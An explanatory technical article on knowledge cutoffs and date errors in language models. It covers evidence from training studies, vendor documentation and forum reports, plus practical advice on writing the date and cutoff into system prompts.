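# Fixing date and knowledge-cutoff errors in language models: supplied dates, retrieval and training

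## What goes wrong when a model does not know the date

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Its developer gathers a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and adjusts billions of numbers in the model, called weights, until the predictions fit that text. The developer then trains the model further on example conversations so that it works as an assistant. After that, the weights stay the same. They hold the model's stored knowledge of the world, which is separate from the information in the prompt, the text supplied with each request.

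A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or no text. A post-cutoff fact is anything that became true after that date.

A language model has no internal clock. Unless the prompt includes today's date or the model can look it up with a tool, it cannot distinguish a request made on the day of its release from one made eighteen months later, so it can only produce a year that seems likely. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) tracked this through the training of OLMo2, a pair of models with public training data that runs to December 2023. Before supervised fine-tuning (further training on example prompts paired with the desired answers), ten different prompts for the current year drew scattered answers, with averages between 2011 and 2016. Afterwards, both models answered 2023 every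 time, which was also the most frequent year in the fine-tuning data. The year a model states therefore seems to come from its last stage of training, and it does not update as time passes.

### From cutoff to use

Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* gives January 2025 as the knowledge cutoff of Gemini 3 Pro. Google released the model ten months later, on 18 November 2025, so at launch it had almost no stored knowledge of that year. Google shut it down on 9 March 2026, fourteen months after the cutoff. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model with the same cutoff, kept answering requests until 1 December 2026, when Google began sending them to a newer model, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a feed that collects product announcements. Some users therefore waited until nearly twenty-three months after the cutoff for a newer model.

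Part of this delay comes before release, because the developer still has to train the assistant's behaviour and test its safety after the main training run. The rest comes after release, because companies build products on a particular model and switching takes work. Customers leaving Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, had to rewrite settings that the newer model no longer accepts. The old model's knowledge is not updated in the meantime. Anthropic's *Models overview* (May 2026) describes every Claude model ID as a "pinned snapshot", meaning that each ID always refers to the same fixed model.

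The gap between a model's knowledge cutoff and its release has become shorter. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), a study of how researchers test models on predicting events, noted the trend, and the developers' pages for more recent models support it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a cutoff of 30 April 2026 for that model, and LLM Reference, a third-party catalogue, dates its announcement to 3 September. The November 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Models overview* lists June 2026, apparently as the cutoff, for all four current Claude models, and Anthropic (2026) dates the release of three of them to September and October. The gap was longer for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026), a benchmark of how well models can tell which facts they know, reports its cutoff as September 2024.

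| Model | Cutoff given by the developer | Release | Months between (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | August 2025 | 11 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | January 2025 | November 2025 | 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | June 2026 | September 2026 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | October 2026 | 4 |

Even if a model's knowledge is three or four months out of date at release, the gap grows by a month every month. Claude Opus 5.5 will be a year out of date by the summer of 2027.

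### Four separate errors

People tend to describe all of this as the model "not knowing the date", but that covers four different failures:

- A wrong "today". A user of the code editor Cursor asked its assistant for the date and got "Wednesday, February 14, 2024", about a year behind, as the user reported in *Cursor doesn't know the date*, a forum thread active in March 2025.
- An outdated fact given as current. Asked which province a Vietnamese town belongs to, a model names one that Vietnam merged into a neighbour in 2025.
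- A true post-cutoff fact denied. A user mentions an election held after the cutoff and the model insists that it has not happened, much as Gemini 3 refused to accept that the year was 2025.
- A misstated cutoff. Claude 3 Opus, with a published cutoff of August 2023, put the end of its own knowledge in 2021, as *LLMLagBench* (2025), a benchmark that estimates cutoffs by testing, recorded.

Fixing one of these failures can leave the others in place. A model whose knowledge ends in November 2024 can report today's date correctly when the date is in its prompt and still name Joe Biden as president of the United States. A person who knew the date and the election result would work out who was president, but the model may produce the name that its training data attached to the office most often. Anthropic seems to have expected that supplying the date would not be enough. According to *Pitfalls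 in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, the instructions for its Claude.ai chatbot, with a cutoff of November 2024, reportedly included a statement that Donald Trump was the current president, along with the date of his inauguration.

A model can give an outdated answer even when it has learned the current one. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tested 16 models on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, which redrew the country's map. On one group of units that the reform had absorbed into others, 12 of the models gave only the old answer in 89 to 100% of cases when the prompt contained no date. The other four, including Claude Opus 5.5, did so in 6 to 70%. Most of the models that had learned about the reform would seem unaware of it when asked a plain question but up to date when the question named it. LLaMA2, a much earlier model, also tended to answer with older information than the latest it had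 learned.

A single model can represent the current year in more than one way. van Adrichem and colleagues compared the year a model states with the year at which its verbs switch from "was" to "is" or "will" after a phrase such as "In 2024 there". In fine-tuned models the two years are usually close, but the model computes them through different internal mechanisms, and none of the interventions the researchers tried reliably changed both. They also tried to infer the current year from the facts a model gives as current, but got no clear answer. A correct reply to "what year is it?" is therefore weak evidence about which year's facts the model will use, or about how it will interpret a date later than its training data.

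### Why the last months before the cutoff are thin

Developers usually publish a model's knowledge cutoff as a single date. That date, or one given in the model's output or prompt, is the stated cutoff. The effective cutoff is the date up to which the model answers reliably in tests, and it is often earlier than the stated one.

The main reason is that people keep writing about an event online for years. Suppose a developer stops collecting text at the end of January 2025. By then, an event from December 2022 has had about two years of follow-up reports, encyclopaedia edits, court rulings and passing mentions, while one from December 2024 has had a few weeks. The training data therefore contains far less about the later event, even though both fall before the cutoff. If something changed in those last weeks, such as a minister or the version of a software library, text describing the old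 state outnumbers text describing the new one many times over. Van Adrichem and colleagues found this kind of imbalance in OLMo2's main training data, which ran to the end of 2023. The year that most often followed the word "In" was 2008 in the first stage of the data and 2010 in the second.

For this reason, Anthropic has published both a training data cutoff and a "reliable knowledge cutoff" for each model, the latter being the date up to which the model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". Its example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has training data through July 2025 but reliable knowledge only through January 2025. In the May 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Models overview*, the gap between the two dates ranges from six months for that model to none for Claude Opus 4.7.

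A model can have two cutoff dates, the end of its training data and its reliable cutoff, and it is easy to publish the wrong one. Anthropic's user help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives August 2025 as the end of Claude Sonnet 4.6's training data. The developer documentation gives January 2026 as the end of the training data and August 2025 as the reliable cutoff, so the help page has probably mislabeled the reliable cutoff.

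A model's knowledge can also end at different dates for different subjects. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) gives the model's cutoff as March 2026 but warns that its knowledge of some domains may stop at January 2025, fourteen months earlier. Users cannot tell from the warning which domains are affected. Google DeepMind's earlier document for a sister model, *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, gave a cutoff of March 2026 with no such warning.

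*LLMLagBench* compares the knowledge cutoff a developer states, the one the model gives when asked, and the points at which the model's answers about dated events measurably worsen. The models tested are from 2024 and early 2025, but the results are still instructive.

| Model | Developer's cutoff | Model's own answer | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | August 2023 | 2021 | April 2023, August 2023 |
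| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | September 2022 | September 2023, March 2024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | none published | October 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025 version) | none published | September 2023 | July 2024 |
| Cohere Command A | July 2024 | June 2024 | February 2023, April 2024 |

Several models have two drops. Thin coverage would produce this pattern, because a model's knowledge would start to decline well before it ended. Claude Sonnet 4's two drops are almost two years apart. The last drop is usually within a few months of the developer's date, so these developers were roughly right about where the data stopped. The models were much less accurate about their own cutoffs. Five of the six in the table gave a cutoff at least seven months before the last measured drop, and only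 Command A gave one after it. One plausible cause is that a model's training data contains a lot about earlier chatbots, some of which had cutoffs in 2021, and little or nothing about the model being trained.

The stated cutoff can also be too early. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives an example of a model whose knowledge ran up to a few months past its stated cutoff, and recommends treating the release date as the only firm upper limit. But a model can have knowledge from after its release if the developer later adds news to its instructions. For someone who wants current answers, a few months of extra knowledge are harmless. Trusting the model on the months just before its stated cutoff is more harmful, because it will often answer with last year's facts without expressing doubt.

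### What this does to a coding assistant

Programmers often run into these errors because software is full of dates. In *Sonnet 3.5 is unaware of current date*, another thread on the Cursor forum, a programmer working in 2025 described debugging with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model often mistook valid dates in the data for future dates and tried to correct them instead of fixing the actual bug. The programmer struggled to convince it that the year was 2025. Sometimes it accepted the date but hard-coded it into the program, which is arguably worse, because a program that should read the computer's clock will then be wrong the next day.

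The stated cutoff of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was April 2024, so nearly everything it had learned from predated 2025. In that older code, a future date is often a bug. The assistant's suspicion of future dates was sensible, but it had the wrong current date and so mistook a 2025 timestamp for a future one.

The user who got the reply about February 2024 had a milder complaint. They wanted "last updated" stamps on developer documentation, and the assistant consistently got the date and year wrong. In the reply with the invented date, the assistant also said it had no access to the current time, but someone reading the stamp in the documentation would not see that warning.

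Both threads are anecdotes and don't show how often this happens. Ordinary testing may miss it, though. In GitLab's *Duo Chat does not know the current date*, a bug report with screenshots from September 2024, staff at the software company found that their assistant could not handle questions that depend on the date, which would include simple ones like what had changed on a task in the last five days. They traced the fault to a missing date in the system prompt, the text that a provider or developer places before the conversation and that the model is trained to treat as instructions. When they looked for test questions, none from their earlier trial sessions had required the date, so they had to make some up.

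In principle, writing the current date into the prompt could correct the model's assumption about today's date and indicate how old its knowledge is. Retrieval (finding current documents and placing them in the prompt) could supply facts from after the cutoff. Training could change which year's facts the model gives by default, what it states as its cutoff, and how it responds to a date later than anything it has learned.

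## Writing the date and the cutoff into the system prompt

The simplest fix is to tell the model the date. Before each request, the application reads the date from the computer's clock and writes it into the system prompt. Chat products usually do this without showing the user, so developers can be surprised when the same model gets the date wrong through an API, the interface that lets programs send requests to each other. In *Does the Gemini API natively know the current date*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user asked whether Google's API adds the date automatically, because their application had to tell past events from future ones. Another user thought it didn't, and nobody from Google replied. OpenAI reportedly does add the date. Developers who aren't sure can add it anyway, since it takes only one extra line.

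Including the current date in the system prompt only addresses errors about what day it is. For the other errors, the prompt also needs to state when the model's knowledge ends, how to treat anything after that, and when to search.

### What Anthropic, Google and OpenAI write

Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its own chat apps. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, these prompts don't apply to the API, so a developer who builds on Claude has to write the equivalent text. For current models, Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off.

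Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), from the Indonesian edition of the documentation, reproduces the November 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 5 in English. One paragraph near the end of the prompt covers all four elements. It gives the end of May 2026 as the model's "reliable knowledge cutoff" and instructs the model to answer as "a highly informed individual in May 2026" would when talking to someone from the current date. The software inserts that date at a placeholder named currentDateTime.

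This wording makes the relationship between the two dates explicit. A prompt that contains only today's date leaves the model to infer that its knowledge is six months old. A well-informed person from May who learned that it was November would assume they had missed some news and be careful about saying who currently holds an office.

For events after the cutoff, the paragraph covers both questions and claims from users. When asked about current news or office holders, the model should give its latest information, note that it may be outdated, and suggest a web search. If a user claims that something happened after May 2026, the model should neither confirm nor deny it without searching. This rule is meant to stop the model from denying true events, and it also guards against accepting whatever a user claims about recent months. Anthropic asks the model to mention its cutoff only when relevant,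 presumably to avoid disclaimers on questions whose answers don't change.

The September prompt in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) has nearly the same paragraph, with June 2026 as the cutoff. It adds that when the model gives a web address, figure or name it can't verify, it should say so, and that when it has no real basis for one, it should say it doesn't know.

Anthropic sometimes writes a specific fact into the prompt. The Opus 5 prompt contains a notice that the company suspended two other models on 12 June 2026 to comply with US export controls and restored access on 1 July. The notice says it is the model's only source of information about these events, tells the model not to deny them, and warns that things may have changed since. Other developers could do the same for the few recent facts their users are most likely to ask about.

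Such a fact doesn't have to be later than the cutoff. Simon Willison, a software developer who compares successive versions of Claude's prompts, noted that the earlier prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 also contained the line about Donald Trump's presidency and inauguration. He explained that without it the model would have denied that Trump was president, partly because it had learned about Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election. The inauguration took place in January 2025, about four months before that model's reliable cutoff. Anthropic dropped the line for Claude Opus 4.7, whose reliable cutoff is January 2026.

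When web search is on, the instructions are apparently much firmer. *Claude Opus 4.7*, an unofficial comparison of two versions of that model's prompt, records a new block that requires the model to search before answering any factual question about the present-day world, such as one about prices, laws or who holds a particular role, however confident it is. Willison concluded, partly from Claude's own description of its prompt, that the web search guidelines are among the parts Anthropic doesn't publish.

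Google offers snippets for developers to put in their own system prompts. Tabbit, a third-party site, reproduces the ones for Gemini 3 Flash. One tells the model to follow the supplied date when it writes search queries, and adds "Remember it is 2026 this year." Another gives January 2025 as the knowledge cutoff. Neither covers what to do when a user mentions an event after that date.

For OpenAI, the evidence comes from users. In the OpenAI community forum thread *`gpt-5.4` system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, dmarkin says that OpenAI adds its own system prompt to every API request, separate from the developer's, and that this prompt contains a cutoff and the current date.

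| | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | Google, Gemini 3 Flash, as copied by Tabbit | OpenAI, GPT-5.4, as reported by dmarkin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current date | Filled in by software | Supplied by the developer, plus a typed year | Added by OpenAI |
| Cutoff | End of May 2026 | January 2025 | June 2024 |
| Later events | Neither confirm nor deny without search | Not covered | Not reported |
| Search | Suggest it to the user | Use the supplied date in queries | Not reported |

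### A template

A developer can adapt the following text, which borrows from the wording above. The application fills in the parts in braces.

```
Today is {weekday}, {date}, where the user is.

Your knowledge is reliable up to {cutoff month and year}. Today's
date is correct even though it is later than that.

You have missed events since then. If the user mentions one, do not
confirm or deny it from memory.

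Search before answering questions about office holders, prices, laws,
software versions or anything else that may have changed. If you
cannot search, give your latest information and say that it may be
outdated.

"Recent" means from {date 30 days ago} to today. Use the code tool
for any other date calculation.
```

| Part | What it is for | How to keep it true |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Replaces the model's guess about today | Read it from the clock for every request |
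| Cutoff | Replaces the model's guess about its own knowledge, and tells it to expect a later date | Store it next to the model's name in the settings, so that both change together |
| Later events | Discourages false denials and easy agreement | Nothing to update |
| Search | Catches facts that the model would otherwise give from memory | Remove the first sentence if the application has no search tool |
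| "Recent" | Turns a vague word into a range of dates | Let the application calculate the range |

The last part follows advice in tianpan.co's *Temporal Context Injection*, a blog post on how to build dates into applications. The post gives the example of an assistant that sorts customers by "recent" activity. Even with today's date in the prompt, "recent" could mean a week or a year. The model will use some period without stating which, and the results will look reasonable until someone checks them against the records.

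### Which cutoff to state

The same post advises developers to state a cutoff about two months earlier than the real one, and attributes the idea to Anthropic's prompts. Anthropic's pages support only part of this.

The prompts give the reliable cutoff, which for some models is earlier than the end of the training data. *Claude Opus 4.6*, an unofficial description of that model's prompt, gives May 2025, while Anthropic's help page says the model's training data ends in August 2025. The gap is three months for this model and varies across models, so it isn't a standard two months. Anthropic labels the earlier date as the limit of reliable knowledge, so it isn't giving the model a false date for the end of its training data.

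For Claude Opus 5, any gap must be very small. Anthropic's Transparency Hub, a set of summaries of its models, gives a cutoff of May 2026, the same month as the prompt. The prompt's notice about export controls also places events that began with a product release on 9 June after the "training-data cutoff". If that is accurate, the training data ended at most about nine days after the stated cutoff.

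The newest models are harder to check. Anthropic's *Models overview* refers readers to the Transparency Hub for both dates, but the Hub's entries for Claude Fable 5.1 and the three Claude 5.5 models give neither.

A developer should state the reliable cutoff if the provider gives one. If the provider gives only the end of the training data, the developer can reasonably subtract a few months, because coverage of the last months is thin. A cutoff that is slightly too early leads to some unnecessary searches and warnings, but these usually do less harm than outdated answers.

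### Where to put the date

Providers reduce cost and delay with prompt caching. They store the result of processing the beginning of a prompt and reuse it when another request begins with exactly the same text. Reuse stops at the first difference. If the prompt opens with the current time to the second, every request has a different opening, so the model has to process the whole prompt again.

tianpan.co describes a team whose response times rose from a few seconds to over 50 after it added such a line. The post doesn't identify the team, so the size of the effect is hard to judge, but the mechanism is well understood. A date without a time changes once a day, so the application loses its cached prompt only once a day.

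Moving the changing text towards the end also helps. In the Claude Opus 5 prompt, the date comes after more than 24,000 characters that don't depend on the day, so nearly all of the prompt can be reused when the date changes. The placeholder's name, currentDateTime, suggests that Anthropic might include the time as well, but the description of the Claude Opus 4.6 prompt shows only a date, 17 February 2026.

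The date's position in the prompt might also affect how well the model uses it, but the advice is inconsistent. tianpan.co claims that research favours the beginning of the system prompt, but doesn't identify the study. Google Cloud's guide to Gemini 3 (January 2026 version) recommends putting the most critical restrictions at the end of a complex request, because the model may drop some that come too early. A Japanese guide that draws on Google's documentation, *Gemini 3 プロンプトエンジニアリングガイド* (2025), recommends putting important constraints at the beginning or in the system prompt. Google's advice isn't specifically about dates. Caching is a better basis for choosing a position than evidence this weak, and the choice can then be tested on the model in question.

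The date can also go in the user's message, which leaves the system prompt unchanged, but the model may then be less able to distinguish the application's text from the user's. Anthropic tells Claude to be cautious about tagged text in a user's message, since users can write these tags too. That warning is mostly about text that pushes the model to act against its values, so a date is unlikely to cause trouble. Still, the system prompt is the better place for a fact the model should treat as true. If the application needs the time of day, that can go in the user's message.

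### Time zones and long sessions

The site tianpan.co recommends writing the date in UTC, the international reference time, so that an application's servers in different countries all produce the same line. But for users, the UTC date is wrong for part of the day. In Los Angeles, it moves to the next day at 4 or 5 p.m., depending on the season. In Tokyo, it is a day behind until 9 a.m.

The post's solution is to add the user's local time and time zone to their message, but its example omits the local date. If a user in New York writes at 9:30 p.m. on 19 April, the system prompt already gives 20 April, and the model has to work out that it is still the 19th for this user. It's safer for the application to write the user's local date directly. This has little effect on caching, because people around the world are on only two calendar dates at once, or three for a couple of hours a day.

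The date can also be wrong after midnight, because some applications assemble the system prompt once and reuse their own copy for an hour or so. In an example from tianpan.co, the prompt is assembled at 11:45 p.m. on 19 April. At 12:15 a.m. the model still receives the 19th as today's date, so when a user asks for a meeting "tomorrow", it books the 20th, which is now today. The provider's prompt cache can't cause this error, because it only reuses text that matches the new request exactly. The fix is to write the date line afresh for every request or discard the stored prompt at midnight.

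Updating the date creates a smaller problem in long conversations. If a user writes "remind me tomorrow" on Monday and returns on Tuesday, the system prompt now gives Tuesday's date, and the model may read the old message as a request for Wednesday. Dating each message when it arrives avoids this. Switching models mid-conversation can also make statements about the cutoff confusing. Anthropic allows this in its apps, so it tells Claude in the system prompt that an earlier message with a different cutoff may still be accurate.

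An agent, a model that works through a task in many steps by using software tools, may run for hours or days. tianpan.co recommends giving it a clock tool, a function that returns the current time in a given time zone. This only helps if the model calls the tool, and a model that wrongly assumes it is still 2025 may not. A long-running agent should therefore also have a fixed date line in its system prompt for the cases where it doesn't call the tool. The tool is still needed for the time of day and for sessions that continue past midnight.

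The post also recommends recording the supplied date with each answer. If a user complains about a wrong deadline, the developer can see whether the application supplied the wrong date or the model miscalculated from the right one.

### Text that goes out of date

Google's advice for Gemini 3 Flash shows how easily a date in a prompt becomes outdated. When the Japanese guide reproduced it on 21 December 2025, the line was "Remember it is 2025 this year," which was wrong eleven days later. The version on Tabbit has 2026, so Google has apparently updated the year. That update didn't correct the copies developers had already pasted into their applications, and the new line will be wrong from 1 January 2027.

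An outdated year in the prompt can be worse than no year. The snippet tells the model to follow the supplied date when searching and then reminds it of the year. Once that year has passed, the two instructions conflict, and the model may search for last year's news. Tabbit advises developers to have the application fill in the year, which solves the problem. If the prompt already includes the full date, they can delete the reminder instead.

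The cutoff line can also become wrong when a developer changes models. Someone who upgrades from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash but leaves the cutoff in the prompt as January 2025 will understate the newer model's general cutoff by more than a year.

Words like "recent" can go out of date in a prompt, just as dates can. In the Claude Opus 5 prompt of 9 November 2026, Anthropic tells the model that users may be confused when a safety system redirects their request from Claude Fable 5 to Opus 5, because the situation is "very recent". According to Anthropic's Transparency Hub, Fable 5 came out in June with a system that redirected requests to the latest Opus model. The outdated phrase is probably harmless here, but "new" or "upcoming" in a prompt about prices or company policy could mislead users months later. Developers can search their prompts for month names, years and words like these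 whenever they change models and at the start of each year.

### Text that the provider adds

A developer can fix their own prompt but may not be able to see or change text that the provider adds. In the thread started by dmarkin, GPT-5.4 gave its cutoff as June 2024, attributed this to its system prompt, and would not reliably state later facts. Another user reported getting news up to June 2025 from the model without web search. If both reports are right, the model was not using about a year of knowledge that it had.

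A third participant reproduced the error, pointed out that OpenAI's documentation lists the cutoff as 31 August 2025, and promised to raise it with the team. The thread records no outcome. In *Stealth Model Swap?*, another thread on the same forum, a user reported that GPT-5.5 also gave June 2024.

These are user reports, and a model can invent a description of its own prompt. Two models might give the same wrong date because OpenAI carried over a prompt line from an older model, or because both learned the date from similar training examples. Someone replying in the second thread advised developers to build applications as though they can't know the cutoff. That is sensible for software that changes its behaviour depending on the date the model gives. To influence the model's own behaviour, a developer can state the documented cutoff in the prompt and test whether the model then answers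 questions about the disputed months.

Hidden text also causes problems for people who test models. Another forum thread makes this complaint in its title, *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*. An evaluation here is a fixed set of questions that developers run repeatedly to see whether a model or a prompt has improved. If the provider inserts a new date every day, the input changes, and a change in the score might come from the date. The real date could also conflict with a test that is set in the past.

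One contributor to the thread quoted a system message from the API, apparently for GPT-5.2, that sets defaults for tone, formatting and length but doesn't include a date. The message lets developer instructions override those defaults, but it's unclear whether they can also override a date or cutoff elsewhere in the hidden prompt. A tester can check for a hidden date or cutoff by sending a request with no system prompt, asking for both, and repeating this on different days. Recording the date of every test run makes it easier to explain odd results later.

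### Knowing the date is different from calculating with it

A model given the correct date can still get the weekday wrong or miscount the days to a deadline. In the thread about the Gemini API, one user asked several Gemini models for the weekdays of a list of dates from the current year, and the models got many wrong. Another user, whose project often referred to yesterday, today and now, reported errors even with the date in the system prompt.

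A program calculates dates by following exact rules for month lengths and leap years, but a language model generates the answer as text, which may look plausible and still be wrong if the model doesn't apply those rules correctly. A study presented at the AI conference AAAI tested models on date questions involving more than one calendar. Their average accuracy was 34.5%, and they did worse on future dates. An agent that wrote and ran code reached 95.31%.

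Converting between calendars is harder than adding ten days to a date, so models probably fail at everyday questions less often than the first figure suggests. The difference between the two figures is still a strong reason to leave the calculation to code. The application can do frequent calculations in advance and put the results in the prompt, as the template does with the weekday and the 30-day range. For anything else, the model can write and run a few lines of code.

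### Whether timestamps reduce accuracy

Some developers hesitate to add a timestamp because of a claim that it reduces a model's accuracy by about 10%. The figure comes from an informal experiment with 10,000 requests. The experimenter ran 20 short tasks with a single correct answer, such as counting the letter "e" in "nevertheless", 20 times each under each of 25 conditions that varied the time given in the prompt. Every hour of the day had roughly the same effect.

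Most of the loss came from how the answers were formatted. Without a time in the prompt, the model answered the question about "nevertheless" with only "4". With a time, it wrote a full sentence containing the same number, which the automatic grader marked wrong because it accepted only the number. According to the experimenter, a line such as "It is currently 2:00 PM" looks like the start of a conversation, so the model replies in a chattier style.

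The experiment also used a temperature of zero, a setting that makes a model give nearly the same answer each time, so the 20 repetitions add little to a single run. It varied the time of day on tasks that had nothing to do with time, so it provides little evidence about adding a date to a prompt that needs one.

The result does matter for software that reads a model's answers automatically, because a program that expects "positive" or "negative" may fail when it receives a sentence. Developers of such programs can leave the time out of the prompt and keep it in their own logs. If the model needs the time, an instruction such as "Respond with only a number" should prevent much of the problem. Developers can check this by testing with the finished product's system prompt.

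## How much of the model's behaviour a supplied date changes

A model that gives the supplied date when asked may not treat it as the present in everything else it writes. It could say that the year is 2026 and still describe a 2025 election as yet to come. Experiments by van Adrichem and colleagues show how much of a model's behaviour a supplied date changes.

### Two measures of the current year

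The stated year is the year a model gives when asked. To find it, the researchers used ten prompts, such as "As of today, what is the year?" and "Write a story, starting with the current year." They took the model's most likely answer to each and rounded the average to a whole year.

The tense-implied year comes from grammar. After "In 1960 there", English text continues with "was" or "were", and after "In 2060 there" it usually continues with "will". The researchers gave the model the prompt "In [year] there" for every year in a range and recorded the probability of each possible next word. The tense-implied year is the first year for which

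P(was) + P(were) < P(is) + P(are) + P(will).

Present and future verbs count together because "In 2025 there is" could begin a sentence about the future, such as "In 2025 there is an election scheduled." These five words account for over 90% of the probability on average in every base model tested, so ignoring the rest loses little. Other wordings gave a similar switch, including sentences where the verb comes before the year, such as "The party was fun in 2019."

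### What each year depends on

In 13 base models (models that have not been fine-tuned), the year implied by tense differed from the training data cutoff by 0.85 years on average. It matched the cutoff year in four models, was one or two years early in eight, and was a year late in one. Thin coverage of the last months before the cutoff could explain why most errors were early. An older method, which looks for the month whose text the model predicts best, was off by 2.71 years on average.

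The switch in tense seems to come directly from the training data. For OLMo2, the researchers counted which verbs followed "In [year] there" in samples of that data. The counts implied a current year of 2020 in the first stage of training data and 2024 in the second. Between the same stages, the year implied by the larger OLMo2 model's own choice of tense moved from 2022 to 2024.

The year the model states becomes consistent only during supervised fine-tuning, and two sets of training runs on OLMo2-1B, the smaller model, help explain why. In one run, the researchers removed every fine-tuning example that contained a number of 1000 or more, which left 76% of the data and no years. Before fine-tuning, the model's answers to the ten prompts had a standard deviation of 15 years. Afterwards, it answered 2021 every time it gave a year, while a control model trained on the unmodified data answered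 2023. Learning to follow instructions was enough to make the answers consistent, even without years in the fine-tuning data.

In the other runs, the researchers kept all the examples and shifted every year in them by a fixed amount. With a shift of 200 years, the model gave the current year as 2223. Smaller shifts moved the answer by the expected amount, give or take a year. The years in the fine-tuning data therefore largely determine which year the model states.

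The two measures also depend on different parts of the model. In OLMo2-7B, the researchers could change the verb by replacing one small component of the model's internal state, at the position of the year in the prompt, with the same component from a prompt about another year. They found no such component for the stated year, because the parts that mattered varied with the wording of the question. This makes it less surprising that a change in one measure often leaves the other unchanged.

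### Attempts to move both years

The researchers tried three methods on versions of OLMo2-1B. The simplest was a system prompt reading "The current year is [target year]", which they tested with every year from 1900 to 2250. An ordinary fine-tuned model output the target year in 50.7% of cases, and its answers were off by an average of 6.82 years. They then fine-tuned another copy with "The current year is 2023" in its system prompt. That year never varied in training, but the model still learned to take the year from the prompt and output the target year in 94.6% of cases.

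The supplied date hardly affected the models' verb tenses. The year implied by the tense matched the target year in 1.4% of cases for the ordinary model and 1.7% for the one trained with the system prompt. These figures come from the paper's text. Its table differs by one or two target years out of 351, giving 51.3% and 94.0% for the stated year and 1.1% and 2.0% for the tense-implied year.

The second method was the year-shifted fine-tuning described above. The third was weight editing, which rewrites a small part of the model's weights to change a particular association. The researchers made separate edits for the stated year and for verb tense. The table gives the year implied by the model's verb tense after each attempt.

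| Target year | Year in system prompt | Year-shifted fine-tuning | Edit aimed at stated year | Edit aimed at tense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 2022 | 2020 | 2023 | 1988 |
| 2005 | 2020 | 2020 | 2023 | 1999 |
| 2008 | 2020 | 2020 | 2022 | 2005 |
| 2017 | 2020 | 2020 | 2022 | 2017 |
| 2029 | 2029 | 2029 | 2022 | 2029 |
| 2041 | 2024 | 2040 | 2020 | 2041 |
| 2058 | 2030 | 2050 | 2022 | 2060 |
| 2223 | 2023 | 2022 | 2020 | 2223 |

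Van Adrichem and colleagues count year-shifted fine-tuning as a failure because it matched the target exactly in only one of eight cases. But moving the years forward by 6, 18 and 35 years, the direction needed to keep a model current, moved the switch in tense all or most of the way to the target. Moving the years back had almost no effect on tense.

Weight editing worked well on whichever year it targeted. The edit for the stated year produced all eight target years, but the model's verbs still switched tense between 2020 and 2023. The edit for tense moved that switch to within six years of every target, but the model still gave the current year as 2022 or 2023. The researchers report the two edits separately, so we don't know whether they would work together in one model. Editing also requires access to the weights, which customers of a commercial API don't have.

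### Other models

The researchers repeated the system prompt test on larger and more recent models, again with 351 target years. The number before the B in each name is the model's size in billions of weights.

| Model | Stated year matched target | Tense-implied year matched target |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 28.8% | 1.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
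| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 57.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 34.5% | 36.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 100% | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

Model size explains little of this. Gemma 3 12B almost always stated the supplied year, but Gemma 3 27B did so less than a third of the time. In two of the smaller models, the prompt determined the year implied by the model's verb tense more often than the year the model stated.

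The low scores for the stated year are surprising, since repeating a year from the prompt should be easy. The scoring may be part of the reason. The stated year is an average over ten prompts, several of which ask for a story or a summary, so one story set in 1950 would spoil the match. A model might also reject target years such as 1900 or 2250 even if it would accept 2027. The paper doesn't break the Gemma results down by target year, so we can't tell how often these models would misstate an ordinary date. The results are still a good reason for developers to check that their model repeats the date correctly.

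The best result for tense was 53.3%, from Qwen 3.5 27B, which is much higher than OLMo2-1B's 1.4% but still far from reliable. The study included no model larger than 27 billion parameters, so it doesn't show how the largest commercial systems behave.

### Dates close to the cutoff

Most of the 351 target years, such as 1900, are irrelevant to normal use. An application needs the model to accept a date a year or two after its cutoff.

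The low success rate for OLMo2-1B comes mainly from these distant targets. Whatever the prompt said, the model's tense-implied year stayed between 2019 and 2030, so it could match only the 12 targets in that range, out of 351. The reported percentages correspond to four or five matches for the ordinary model and six or seven for the one trained with a system prompt, or between a third and just under 60% of those 12 targets. Some of these matches probably required no change, because the model's verbs already switched tense in the early 2020s.

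The 2029 row of the table is more encouraging. A single line in the prompt moved OLMo2's switch in verb tense to 2029, six years after its training data ends. This shows that a supplied date can move the switch past the cutoff, even in a small model, but not that it will do so reliably. With 2041 in the prompt the switch came at 2024, and with 2058 it came at 2030, so the verbs were not simply following the supplied year. The researchers list no individual results for supplied years between 2017 and 2029, which include the dates that matter most in practice.

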